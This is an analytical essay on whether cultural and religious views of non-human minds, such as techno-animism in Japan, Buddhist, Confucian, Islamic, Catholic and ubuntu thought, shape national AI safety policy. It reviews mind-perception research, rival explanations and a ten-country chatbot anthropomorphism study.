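# Do cultural differences in views of non-human minds change national approaches to AI safety?

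## The claim that culture shapes AI safety policy, and how to test it

Mind perception means judging that something has mental capacities, whether or not it has them. People do this with other people, pets, gods and, increasingly, robots and chatbots. Some psychologists and policy writers think that cultures differ in how readily they see minds in machines. They also think this difference influences approaches to AI safety, the work and rules meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. If they are right, a country's religious and philosophical past helps explain how its government handles AI today.

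### The claim at its strongest

The fullest scholarly version of this claim comes from psychology. In *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023) start from animism, the belief that objects, places or natural things can have spirits or souls. Early societies in both Asia and Europe may have held it widely. They argue that over the last 3,000 years, Buddhism and Shinto kept a place for non-human spirits, while Western thought moved towards anthropocentrism, the view that humans are separate from other beings and rank above them. In their account, people who grow up with Shinto can accept a robot as another inhabitant of the natural world, an idea called techno-animism, while those who grow up with anthropocentrism see it as an outsider that threatens jobs and human uniqueness. Popular stories strengthen both attitudes. Japanese children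 watch Doraemon, a robot cat who helps a family's young son, and Americans watch *The Terminator*.

Yam and colleagues discuss policy only briefly, near the end of their paper. They note that Asia is quicker to deploy much of the AI that the West invents, and suggest long regulatory reviews and public worry as reasons. They concede that most of their proposed mechanisms are untested.

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that has surveyed people from more than 70 countries about AI, predicts that a nation that views AI as a tool will probably write laws about utility and risk management, while one that sees the potential for consciousness may favour frameworks with other ethical considerations. It expects these differences to make global standards harder to agree on. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (2026) also treats culture as an influence on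 governance as well as on opinion, and attributes Japan's favourable view of AI mainly to the place of robots in its everyday culture.

These versions predict different laws. Yam and colleagues argue that a tradition of souls in things makes people comfortable with machines, which ought to mean quick deployment and light rules. For the Collective Intelligence Project, belief in machine minds adds a new subject to regulate, which is how humans treat the machine. One could argue just as easily that a machine with a mind of its own is frightening, so a country of believers would regulate hardest. If light rules, extra rules and harsh rules all count as evidence that culture shapes policy, no law could count against it, so a fair test has to specify beforehand which kind of rules the belief should produce.

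### What people see when they see a mind

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) gives the standard account of how people perceive minds. Visitors to a website compared thirteen characters in pairs, including a baby, a frog, a family dog, an adult woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey asked about a single capacity, such as feeling pain, or a personal judgment, such as which character the visitor liked more. Across 2,399 completed surveys, the capacities fell into two groups, and ratings within each group rose and fell together from character to character. The first group, experience, is the perceived capacity to feel things such as pain, pleasure, hunger or fear. The second, agency, is the perceived capacity to plan, decide and act. Experience accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in the ratings and agency for 8 per cent.

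Most people think an adult human has plenty of both feeling and agency. A dog has feelings, but few people think it weighs right and wrong, which is why nobody now puts a dog on trial for biting. A robot is closer to the reverse. Theriault and Young (2014) use it as an example of something people may credit with complex goals but with less capacity for pain or fear.

People attach different moral consequences to agency and experience. When Gray and colleagues asked which of two characters deserved punishment for causing a death, the answers correlated much more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22). When they asked which character it would be more painful to harm, the answers correlated more strongly with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26). Experience thus bears on moral standing, which means being owed consideration for one's own sake, while agency bears on responsibility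 and, for AI, on what the system might do if nobody stops it. A society that believed machines could feel but not plan would have reason to discuss their welfare and little reason to fear losing control of them.

*Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (Weisman, Dweck and Markman, 2017) challenges the two-part scheme. Participants each rated a character, such as a beetle or a robot, on 40 capacities, instead of comparing many characters on one. The capacities formed three clusters, which Weisman and colleagues named body, heart and mind, and each mixed some agency with some experience. They allow that agency and experience may still describe how people tell different kinds of beings apart, which is the comparison that matters for machines. The samples are a bigger problem for cross-cultural work. Weisman and colleagues studied American adults, and Gray and colleagues' typical respondent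 was white and Christian with some college education, so neither study can establish that people in Osaka or Lagos divide up minds in the same way.

Mind perception is distinct from anthropomorphism and animism. Anthropomorphism is attributing human characteristics to something that is not human, and it can be shallow, as when a driver names a car but doesn't think it feels anything. Animism does not require human likeness, so a worshipper may honour the spirit of a mountain without believing that the mountain plans or suffers.

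### Having a mind, being likeable and being dangerous

Believing that a machine has a mind, liking it and thinking it dangerous are three separate judgments, and a person can make any one without the others. Popular accounts of Japan often link them, saying that the Japanese love robots because they see souls in them, and therefore do not fear AI.

People can worry about an AI system that runs a power grid without attributing intentions to it, just as nobody attributes intentions to a nuclear reactor. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, liken public reactions to AI to reactions to nuclear energy, where demand for regulation also rises and falls with perceived risk. Someone can also grow fond of a navigation app while thinking it neither conscious nor risky. And a person might suspect that a chatbot dimly feels something, yet find it dull and harmless.

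Experiments also suggest that seeing a mind in a machine can make people uneasy. In *Feeling robots and human zombies* (Gray and Wegner, 2012), 45 people read about a supercomputer. Those who read that it could feel hunger and fear rated their unease at 3.27 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.36 for those who read that it could plan and control itself and 1.22 for those who read about an ordinary powerful computer. This is the opposite of what we would expect if believing that robots have souls made people comfortable with them, though the sample was small and came from one American city.

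Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 American adults to rate ChatGPT's mental capacities, then gave them quiz advice attributed to ChatGPT. The average ratings were 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Participants who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took the advice more often. Those who saw it as more conscious did not, although they reported more trust in ChatGPT in general. Asking people whether they trust AI and observing whether they take its advice could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same population.

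The kind of mind an AI is described as having also affects how threatening people find AI. In four experiments reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026), 2,702 Americans read about an imaginary assistant. Describing the assistant as autonomous raised the perceived threat of AI in all three experiments that varied autonomy. Describing it as sentient (able to sense and feel) raised perceived threat in only one of three, though it increased people's perception of a mind more than autonomy did.

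### The four links

For culture to shape national policy and then world politics by way of machine minds, four links have to hold in a row.

| Link | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition to mind perception | People from animist traditions see more agency or experience in the same machine, even at equal age, income and use of AI | No gap, or a gap that vanishes between people with similar lives |
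| Mind perception to fear or trust | Raising perceived mind in experiments moves fear or trust the same way each time | No movement, or movement whose direction changes from study to study |
| Fear or trust to national policy and research | Laws and research priorities follow national attitudes, and the attitudes come first | Similar publics live under very different laws, or attitudes change only after the law does |
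| National policy to international agreement | States divide in negotiations by their view of machines, even where their interests coincide | States divide by power, alliance or industry, and states with opposed traditions sign the same text |

The correlation between the two ends of a causal chain shrinks quickly as links are added. Suppose every link had a correlation of 0.5, which is high for social science, and each stage affected later ones only through the next. Tradition would then correlate with national policy at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.13, and with international agreement at about 0.06. Real data would not fit this arithmetic exactly, because the early links concern individuals and the later ones concern states, and population averages can correlate more strongly than individual measurements do. Still, solid evidence for one link is rather weak evidence that the two ends are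 connected.

Correlations within a single link can also mislead. In the Corion experiments, people who thought AI was more harmful also supported bans on advanced AI more strongly, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. But when Pauketat and colleagues raised perceived harm by making Corion autonomous, support for bans did not rise. Making Corion sentient raised support in one experiment, lowered it in the next and had no effect in the last. Evidently, fear of AI and support for strict rules can be correlated even when raising one does not raise the other.

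Culture might also affect policy in ways unrelated to beliefs about minds. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that people in countries with high *uncertainty avoidance* (a society's discomfort with unpredictable situations), such as Poland, France and Italy, are more likely to demand strong oversight of AI. That would be a cultural effect on regulation, but it would not be evidence that animism or beliefs about machine consciousness cause it.

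### Rival explanations

Five other explanations compete with culture. Each can be true alongside it, so the useful cases are those where their predictions part.

If economic interest drives AI safety policy, governments should regulate according to what they stand to gain. A country with a large AI industry or a shortage of workers would regulate AI lightly, whatever its people believe about non-human minds. If culture drives policy, countries with similar traditions should regulate alike even when their economies differ. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey experiment, which 14,239 people took in December 2025, respondents in China and India showed the weakest preference for safety over innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg suspect the reason is a desire for economic growth. To explain the result by culture, researchers would have to identify something more specific than being "Eastern"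 that Chinese and Indian traditions share and Brazilian and German ones lack.

If legal tradition shapes AI policy, a country's AI law should resemble its earlier law on data, medicines or product safety. A state that requires approval before sale for other products should tend to require it for AI. If views of machine minds shape the policy instead, a country's AI law should differ from its other laws by being unusually strict or lenient towards the systems that seem most alive.

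Exposure to technology is harder to separate from culture, because Yam and colleagues include it among their own explanations. If exposure shapes attitudes, users and non-users in the same country should differ, and opinion should shift within years. Attitudes inherited from Shinto or Christianity should change much more slowly, and should differ between people from different traditions even when they have equal contact with machines. Contact may not make people fonder of robots, since people who live with them also see them fail.

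Trust in government is a rival explanation, but either high or low trust could make people welcome AI. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) describes a *stewardship* pathway, in which people welcome AI because they trust institutions to govern it, and a *substitution* pathway, in which they welcome it because they distrust the humans it might replace. As with the cultural claim, a test of this explanation therefore has to predict the direction of the effect in advance, or no result could count against it. Trust can also explain fear of AI without any reference to minds. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) cites studies from Southern Europe and Latin America in which worry about losing jobs to AI was especially acute where trust was low. However, Lundgren and Tallberg found that trust in government made no difference to whether people wanted AI regulated at all.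 The cultural claim holds up only if beliefs about machine minds still make a difference among people who trust their government equally.

Strategic rivalry is perhaps the easiest explanation to distinguish from culture. It predicts that the powers competing for the lead in AI will resist international control, whatever their traditions. If culture were the main influence, the United States should resemble Britain and Germany, and China should differ from all three. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, the public in Britain, Germany, Brazil, India and South Africa preferred international to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference, so the two rivals differed from the other countries, as rivalry predicts. The experiment measured public opinion, however, and diplomats may behave differently.

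### Why countries make poor stand-ins for cultures

Nearly all the evidence compares countries, which are not the same as cultures. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, criticise researchers for using the two words interchangeably. They pooled 558 studies of cultural values and found that about 80 per cent of the variation lay within countries. But *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* cites evidence that people are culturally more alike within national borders than across them. Both findings can be true, just as Dutch people are taller on average than Italians although heights vary widely in both countries.

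Cultural groups do not always match national borders. Yam and colleagues give an example from China, where regions that historically grew rice still differ in thinking style from regions that grew wheat. Other groups span several countries. The widest gap in the Collective Intelligence Project's data, 78 percentage points on one statement about machine consciousness, is between language and regional groups such as Arabic speakers and Southern Europeans. This makes the data a poor match for the project's prediction, which is about nations, because Arabic speakers have no common government to set AI policy.

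People also see minds in machines for reasons that have little to do with tradition. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reviews research in which people were more inclined to do so if they were lonely, younger or trying to make sense of a robot's behaviour. A country with more lonely or young people could therefore score higher without any difference in worldview. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of attitudes to military AI, applies similar reasoning. It predicts that the same factors drive opinion in every country, and that national gaps come mostly from differences in the makeup of their populations.

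Suppose Japan regulated AI more lightly than Germany. Shinto could explain the difference, but so could Japan's ageing and shrinking population, its legal history, or its different set of allies and rivals. Comparing two countries cannot separate that many causes. Policy may even have helped to produce the friendly attitude toward robots that is supposed to explain it. Yam and colleagues note that the Japanese government has long promoted social robots to make up for a shortage of workers, that the mass media backed the effort, and that the strategy has influenced people's sense of identity.

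Adding more countries to a comparison provides less evidence than their number suggests, because neighbours share history and so are not separate tests. *Neighbours and relatives* gives the example of Nobel prizes and IKEA stores, which correlate across countries because both are concentrated in northern Europe. China, Japan and South Korea share a Buddhist inheritance, but all three are also among the four largest markets for industrial robots, so a pattern they have in common could be attributed to exposure to robots as easily as to religion. Samples of countries also tend to be tiny. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between a country's cultural distance from the United States and how much its users anthropomorphise AI, but with ten countries a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant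 by the usual test.

Comparing religious groups within one country avoids much of the confounding in comparisons between countries. In Singapore, Buddhists, Muslims and Christians live under the same government and laws, and in the same economy. If all three groups saw equally little mind in the same chatbot, it would be hard to attribute the gap between Tokyo and Berlin to religious tradition.

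## What religious and philosophical traditions say about minds in things

A comparison of Buddhists, Muslims and Christians in Singapore would be a fair test only if we knew beforehand what each group should think of a chatbot. Yam and colleagues expect people from Buddhist and Shinto backgrounds to be at ease with machines and people from Christian backgrounds to be wary. That expectation rests on a particular reading of the religions, which several scholars of Japan think is mistaken.

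### From souls in objects to friendly robots

The techno-animism argument starts with the claim that Japanese tradition attributes souls to objects. Its supporters add that people in modern Japan still see souls in objects, including machines, and that anyone who sees a soul in a machine will feel friendly towards it. They conclude that Japan accepts robots more readily than the West, where religion reserved the highest kind of soul for humans.

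In *日本人とロボット* ("Japanese people and robots"), the philosopher Makoto Kureha (2021) traces the idea of "techno-animism" to a speech the anthropologist Tadao Umesao gave at a design congress in Kyoto in 1973. Umesao said that animism was still alive in Japan, and that the gods had moved with the people from the countryside to the cities and now lived in buildings, tools and machines. As evidence, he noted that people hung New Year decorations on their cars and put rice cakes in front of their televisions. Takuji Okuno used the term "techno-animism" in an essay ten years later, and the American anthropologist Anne Allison made it widely known abroad in 2006.

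Shinto has the best-known version of the premise about souls. Supporters of the theory usually say that its *kami*, or gods and spirits, inhabit everything. Motoori Norinaga, the eighteenth-century scholar who wrote the classic commentary on Japan's oldest surviving chronicle, defined a kami more narrowly, as anything extraordinary and awe-inspiring, whether good or evil. Under his definition, thunder, foxes and emperors could qualify, but an ordinary appliance would not. A machine that did qualify might be evil.

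The roboticist Masahiro Mori instead drew on Buddhism to argue that robots have buddhanature. In *The Buddha in the Robot* (1974), he describes buddhanature as the principle or law that moves everything, not an organ, and says it is as present in rocks and bacteria as in people. Since the Buddha created human beings, he reasons, whatever humans make also comes from the Buddha, so robots must share in buddhanature. Mori also sees control as mutual, because a driver steers a car but the car makes the driver's hands and feet move in particular ways. He considers both controller and controlled to be expressions of buddhanature.

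Buddhanature is an odd foundation for the claim that Japanese people see minds in robots, because it is neither agency nor experience, and a robot has no more of it than a pebble has. It doesn't make a thing safe either. Mori finds it in floodwater that sweeps away houses, and in Devadatta, the cousin who tried to kill the Buddha. Mori also proposed the *uncanny valley*, the idea that an artificial body frightens people when it is almost but not quite human. Frederik Schodt (2020), in *The Metaphysical Can Opener*, recalls that Mori came to Buddhism through his research on robots.

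Other Buddhists have rejected Mori's starting point. The *Mahaparinirvana Sutra*, a main source for the doctrine of buddhanature, attributes it to all sentient beings but excludes walls, tiles and stones. The Chinese monk Zhanran argued in the eighth century that insentient things have it too, and the Japanese Zen master Dōgen, on whom Mori relies, extended it to everything that exists. A Buddhist who followed the sutra would have to ask whether a robot can feel before deciding whether it has buddhanature.

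Writers often cite Frédéric Kaplan, who worked at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris, to explain the Western side of the contrast. His *Who Is Afraid of the Humanoid?* (2004) compared aspects of Japanese culture with Western myths and novels about artificial beings. *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome*, by Syrdal, Nomura and colleagues, summarises his thesis that Westerners define themselves partly through the technology they create, so building an artificial human feels like a transgression, as it does in *Frankenstein*. In Japan, he argues, technology has no such special position, and robots are subject to the same ordinary rules of conduct as anything else.

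Kaplan's contrast could hold even if nobody in Japan believed that machines have souls. Japanese people might accept robots because robots raise no deep question for them, which is nearly the opposite of techno-animism. The survey evidence is also mixed. Syrdal and colleagues found Japanese respondents more worried than British ones about what humanoid robots would do to human relationships, but Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn, in *Differences on social acceptance of humanoid robots between Japan and the UK*, found the British more negative.

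### Seeing a soul is not the same as making a friend

Kureha's most damaging objection is that people can see a soul in a thing without liking it. In Japanese folklore, tools used for many years can acquire souls and become *tsukumogami*, gods or monsters, some of which curse humans. Someone who hits a faulty television in anger is also, in a sense, treating it as alive. In one study Kureha cites, children thought of a robot as humanlike but still abused it, some out of curiosity or for fun.

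He therefore considers one half of the theory partly supported, because Japanese students in the surveys he reviews were more likely than British, Irish or American students to say that objects can have souls. He finds no good evidence for the other half, that Japanese people have a special affection for robots in general.

Kureha also doubts that this affection comes from an ancient harmony with nature. Citing the historian Conrad Totman, he points out that the Japanese twice cut down enough forest to cause a crisis before they industrialised. The shogunate and the villages saved the remaining woods by replanting and limiting logging, for practical reasons rather than out of love for trees.

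Even the belief that objects have souls may be less general than it sounds. Gygi, in *Robot Companions*, describes how Buddhist priests consecrate a statue in an "eye-opening" ceremony, after which worshippers treat it as a real presence of the Buddha. If every object already had a spirit, the ceremony would be unnecessary. Worshippers also don't expect the statue to do anything. According to legend, the priest Eikan was astonished when a statue of the Buddha Amida stepped down from its altar in 1082 and joined him as he walked around it.

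Gygi finds the same pattern with robots. In the early 1980s, many Japanese factories held consecration ceremonies for their robots, but they stopped as robots became common. He also discusses the anthropologist Akinori Kubo's fieldwork among owners of AIBO, Sony's robot dog. One AIBO walked up to a paper screen, looked around and thrust its head through. Its owner put this down to the dog's reckless personality, though an engineer would have suspected a faulty sensor. Gygi argues that people see life in a machine more when it resists them than when it obeys. If he is right, this habit is a drawback for safety, because an owner who mistakes a malfunction for personality has less reason to report it.

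### How old is the tradition?

Japanese friendliness towards robots may be fairly recent. *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'* (Šabanović, 2014) cites research showing that popular Japanese images of robots from the 1930s depicted threatening machines arriving from abroad. Exhibitions now present *karakuri*, mechanical dolls from the Edo period (1600–1867), as the ancestors of today's robots. But the dolls had fallen into relative obscurity until the 1960s, when they became useful as evidence against the charge that Japan had taken its technology from elsewhere. Šabanović calls the result an invented tradition, the historians' term for a recent practice that people present as old.

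She also found that roboticists use culture to justify their work. She interviewed 25 researchers at Japanese laboratories, and most of those who talked about culture brought it up themselves, although they knew she was comparing Japan with the United States. A professor at Waseda University told her that a European at a conference had called his view of the mind wrong. The professor attributed the disagreement to Japan's strong animism, which he thought made it easy to imagine a mind in a stone or an artificial thing. This kind of explanation sets Japanese robotics apart from foreign competitors, whether or not the robots' buyers believe it.

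The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson connects the self-image to the state. She told Daniel White in an interview that advanced robots are so expensive that they depend on government and company money, and so tend to reflect the values of those who pay. Her book *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2018) examines Innovation 25, a 2007 plan in which Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's government imagined humanoid robots living with families by 2025. In their review of the book, Shibe and Tebble single out her account of the family registry, a record of membership in a Japanese household. Paro, a robot seal for elderly patients, has been given a registry, although foreign residents cannot get one, nor can ethnic Koreans without Japanese citizenship, even if their families have lived in Japan for generations. On this reading, friendly robots appeal to conservatives partly because they are not immigrants.

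Robertson was less sceptical in a 2010 article, quoted by Gygi, that named Shinto as the main reason Japanese people see robots as benevolent. Gygi criticises her for treating Shinto as an unbroken ancient belief. He argues that its image as a gentle nature religion owes much to a group of Japanese intellectuals of the 1970s, 80s and 90s. In her interview with White, Robertson said that roboticists' religious backgrounds do not seem to affect how they work together in the laboratory.

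An invented tradition can still change how people behave. A child who often hears that the Japanese love robots may grow up to love them, whether the idea dates from 1973 or from antiquity. But if ministries and companies spread the idea in order to sell robots, the policy came before the attitude. The promotion has continued. *Staging the Robot*, which draws on 14 months of fieldwork in Japanese and British laboratories in 2022–2023, describes how the Japanese state, industry, media and universities advocate care robots while often overlooking the people who are supposed to use them.

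### History, religion and exposure

Yam and colleagues offer historical, religious and exposure-based explanations for the difference between Asia and the West, but combine the historical and religious ones into a single account. Medieval Christianity ranked everything in a "great chain of being", with rocks at the bottom, followed by plants, animals, humans, angels and finally God. As belief in God weakened, humans moved from near the top of this order to its centre.

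They argue that this history would make machines seem like threatening outsiders because people favour their own group, and because those who believe humans are uniquely intelligent have more to lose when a machine outperforms them. An essay from the MIT Media Lab, *why westerners fear robots and the japanese do not*, names industrial-scale slavery as another historical cause.

Exposure includes both seeing robots in the media and encountering them in person. Yam and colleagues cite a study in which Germans liked and trusted social robots less than Chinese and Korean participants did, possibly because Germans mostly encounter robots as welding arms in factories. But Yam and colleagues also think that animism probably encouraged Japan's friendly robot cartoons, so an effect of the cartoons could be an indirect effect of religion. Studying Japanese Christians could help to separate the two,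 since they grow up with the same cartoons as other Japanese people. If they are just as fond of robots, it would be hard to attribute that fondness to Shinto belief.

Yam and colleagues take most of their Asian examples from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They acknowledge that researchers have neglected South and Southeast Asia, where about a third of humanity lives. Hundreds of millions of people there are Muslims, and most Filipinos are Catholics.

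### Confucian roles and African personhood

Even in East Asia, animism is only part of the religious and philosophical inheritance. Confucius advised people to respect the spirits but keep their distance from them. In the third century BCE, his follower Xunzi described a ranking much like the great chain of being. He wrote that fire and water have energy but no life, plants have life but no awareness, and animals have awareness but no sense of duty. Humans have all four, which he thought made them the noblest things in the world. If ranking humans above animals makes people fear robots, we would expect people in Confucian societies to fear them too.

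Wang Yangming, a Confucian of the Ming dynasty, thought that a fully humane person forms one body with all things and feels regret even at the sight of broken tiles and stones. But this regret reflects the person's character and does not imply that a tile can suffer.

Confucians have usually cared more about roles than about inner lives. In the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, good government means that rulers act as rulers, ministers as ministers, fathers as fathers and sons as sons. A Confucian might therefore ask what role a machine has before asking whether it is conscious. A robot that carries boxes would raise few objections, but one that looks after an elderly parent is a harder case. Confucius complained that people who merely feed their parents do no more for them than for their dogs and horses. He wanted sons to show their parents reverence, which they can't easily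 delegate to a robot.

Relationships are also central to *ubuntu*, a southern African ethic that people often sum up with a Zulu saying, "a person is a person through other people". Writing about African thought more generally, the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued in 1984 that individuals become persons by degrees as they take up obligations in a community, so a newborn is not yet fully a person in this sense. Kwame Gyekye, a Ghanaian philosopher, objected that people are persons from the start because of their capacity for reason and moral judgment, which a community develops but does not create.

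For Menkiti, then, a machine could count as a person only if it took up a place among people who held it to its duties, while for Gyekye it would need the right capacities, whether or not anyone accepted it. Thaddeus Metz, who works in South Africa, proposed a broader standard in 2012. He gives some moral standing to any being with which humans could share a life and whose good they could promote, which includes many animals. A robot would qualify only if things could go well or badly for it. Like Shinto animism, ubuntu may be younger as a doctrine than its reputation suggests. Christian Gade's study of written sources found that authors began to describe it as a philosophy only in the second half of the twentieth century.

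### Souls that only God can give

Muslims and Catholics generally hold that the human soul comes from God, so no engineer could make one. In the Quran, God breathes his spirit into the first human being. He tells Muhammad to answer people who ask about the spirit that it belongs to God's command and that they have little knowledge of it. In a well-known hadith (a report of Muhammad's words), people who make images will be ordered on the day of judgment to bring them to life. This resembles the taboo that Kaplan found in the West, but Muslim engineers still designed machines in human form. Al-Jazari, who served a court in what is now Turkey, described mechanical musicians and servants in a book of 1206.

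Muslims also disagree about whether lifeless things have some awareness. According to one verse of the Quran, everything in the heavens and the earth glorifies God, though humans do not understand how. Some commentators take this literally, while others think a stone praises God only in that its existence points to its maker. A Muslim who reads the verse literally could accept that a machine has some hidden awareness but deny that it has a human soul.

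Thomas Aquinas, the most influential Catholic philosopher, held that plants and animals have souls, as people do, because he used "soul" to mean whatever makes a body alive. He thought only the human soul can reason and survive death, and the *Catechism of the Catholic Church* adds that God creates each human soul directly. A computer is not alive, so on this account it has no soul, even if it produces good arguments.

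In October 2026, Pope Leo XIV warned AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, and said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight (*Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, Catholic World News, 2026). Neither point depends on the doctrine of the soul. An atheist could also worry that a company will blame its AI system for the company's own actions.

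Christianity is not uniformly anthropocentric either. Francis of Assisi called the sun his brother, and Pope Francis, in *Laudato si'* (2015), condemned a "tyrannical anthropocentrism" that ignores other creatures. Some Christians have also experimented with religious robots. According to Buddhistdoor Global's *Does Artificial Intelligence Have Buddha-nature?*, a robot gave blessings at a German Protestant exhibition in 2017, a year after a Beijing monastery introduced a robot monk. Yam and colleagues note that the German robot has not caught on, but see robot priests as a growing trend in Japan.

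### Kinship with non-humans

The essay *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018) makes the most direct case for admitting AI into a community. Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought, in which people can have relatives who are not human. They ask whether AI could be one of these relatives, and they object to treating it as a mere tool or a slave. Kite starts with stones, which the Lakota regard as ancestors with knowledge of their own. AI hardware is made from metals and minerals from the earth, so on her account people owe respect to these materials even before any code is written.

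Kinship carries more obligations than the companionship in the techno-animism story. Relatives have duties to each other, so a machine that takes without giving back would be a bad relative, and a company that ruined a river to build one would have wronged other kin. This view could lead to stricter rules on AI.

The essay presents perspectives from three different peoples, and there is no single Indigenous doctrine about machines. Animist communities also don't necessarily think that everything is alive. The anthropologist Irving Hallowell, who worked with the Ojibwe in Canada, once asked an old man whether all the stones around them were alive. The man thought for a long time and answered, "No! But some are." Norinaga would probably have agreed. People from such traditions might see a spirit in one machine, perhaps one they had known for years or that had behaved strangely, without seeing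 spirits in AI as a category. A survey that asks only about "AI" or "robots" would miss such beliefs.

### Stories as a separate route

People may also learn what to expect of machines from fiction, whatever their religion. When Syrdal and colleagues asked people where their impressions of humanoid robots came from, 57 per cent of the British respondents and 68 per cent of the Japanese named only fictional sources. Fictional robots are a poor guide to real ones. According to a review of *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* in *Asian Ethnology*, Robertson watched robot cartoons as a child in Japan and later realised how clumsy real robots were in comparison.

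Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's collection *Imagining AI* (2023) covers stories about intelligent machines from many parts of the world. Both friendly and fearful stories appear in East and West alike. In the *Liezi*, an old Daoist book, a craftsman presents a king with an artificial man that sings and dances. When it winks at the royal concubines, the king is ready to execute its maker, who saves himself by taking the figure apart to show that it is made only of leather, wood and glue. Astro Boy, Japan's most famous robot hero, is rejected by the creator who built him to replace a dead son. Americans grew up with R2-D2 and the Jetsons' robot maid as well as *The Terminator*.

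Stories also spread between countries more easily than religions do. If fiction shapes attitudes more than doctrine does, a Japanese fan of American science fiction should have attitudes closer to an American fan's than to those of a Japanese neighbour who prefers Doraemon. Attitudes should also change within a generation, as new films and series replace the old.

### What each tradition would predict

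Norinaga and the techno-animists would expect different things of the same Shinto worshipper, so the predictions below apply to particular interpretations of a tradition rather than to whole religions. The texts do not mention modern AI, so the rules in the third column are inferences from them.

| Reading of the tradition | What followers should think of an advanced AI system | Rules they should favour | What would count against the prediction |
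|---|---|---|---|
| Shinto, according to techno-animists | It has a soul and makes a good companion | Quick deployment and light rules | Followers see souls in machines but like them no better |
| Shinto, according to Norinaga | It has a spirit only if it is extraordinary, and may be dangerous | Caution with the most powerful systems | Followers see as much spirit in a vacuum cleaner as in the most powerful AI |
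| Buddhism, according to Mori | It shares buddhanature with everything else | Care in how people use all machines | Followers treat robots as special among objects |
| Buddhism, according to the *Mahaparinirvana Sutra* | It matters for its own sake if it can feel | Protection for machines that show signs of feeling | Signs of feeling make no difference |
| Confucian ethics of roles | It is acceptable in some roles and not in others | Strict rules for family care and government, lighter ones elsewhere | Followers judge the same machine alike in every role |
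| Islamic and Catholic teaching on the soul | It has no human soul, however clever it is | Human responsibility and no legal personhood for AI | Devout believers are as open to AI personhood as lapsed ones |
| Ubuntu, according to Metz | It has moral standing only if it has a good that people can promote | Protection for communities first, and for machines only if they can be harmed | Followers grant standing to machines that nobody can help or harm |
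| Kinship in *Making Kin with the Machines* | It could become a relative, with duties on both sides | Duties to machines and to the land that supplies their materials | Followers accept AI as kin but see no duties towards it |

Only the techno-animist reading of Shinto implies that belief in machine minds leads to light regulation. To test any of these predictions, researchers would need to ask people what they believe and how often they practise, because nationality and religious affiliation don't show either. This is especially important in Japan, where Yam and colleagues' figure of over 80 per cent for participation in Shinto counts anyone who takes part in some of its practices. A person can visit a shrine at New Year without having any opinion about whether machines have souls.

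## How much mind people in different countries see in machines

If techno-animism is right, people in Japan should see more of a mind in a given machine than people in Germany or the United States do. Robin Schimmelpfennig and three colleagues at Google Research collected some of the best evidence on this in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. They had 3,500 people talk to a chatbot and then describe it, 1,100 in a ten-country survey and the rest in a six-country experiment.

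### Four minutes with a chatbot

The ten-country survey had 200 participants from the United States and 100 each from Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Brazil. Between August and October 2024, each spent at least four minutes talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about everyday subjects such as food. Nigerians used English, Indians used Hindi, and everyone else used their country's main language. Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to pretend to be human. Afterwards, participants rated it on ten attributes. The main scale ran from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike).

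The average rating of how humanlike people found the chatbot was 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Individual ratings in the two groups overlapped a lot. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person from the higher-scoring group would have found the chatbot more humanlike about two times in three.

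Schimmelpfennig and colleagues identified the two groups only after seeing their results, and sorting countries by score always produces some gap. If all ten countries had the same true average, chance alone would put about 0.2 points between the top six and the bottom four with samples of this size. The actual gap was more than three times as large, so it is unlikely to be noise.

### Japan is in the wrong group

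Japan was in the lower group with Germany and the United States, although techno-animism would put it near the top of such a ranking and Western countries near the bottom. Religion also poorly explains which countries were in which group. The higher group included two mostly Muslim countries, mostly Hindu India, two countries with a Catholic heritage, and Nigeria, which has large Muslim and Christian populations. Brazilians and Mexicans inherited the same Christian ranking of beings as Germans, but they found the chatbot more humanlike than the Japanese did.

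The lower four are the only high-income countries among the ten. Perhaps people in rich countries have had longer to get used to talking machines. But Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no significant difference between heavy and light users of AI, so personal experience with chatbots probably isn't the reason.

In the six-country experiment, some of the 2,400 participants used a chatbot with a human name, a casual style, uneven response times and a warm manner, while others used a plain, factual one. The humanlike version scored 0.39 points higher overall. It had a clear effect in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but no detectable effect in Japan, India or Egypt. Scores in India and Egypt may already have been too high to rise much, but those in Japan were not. A chatbot with the human name and casual style but without the warmth lowered Japanese participants' trust. These national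 results are tentative because only about 100 people in each country used each version.

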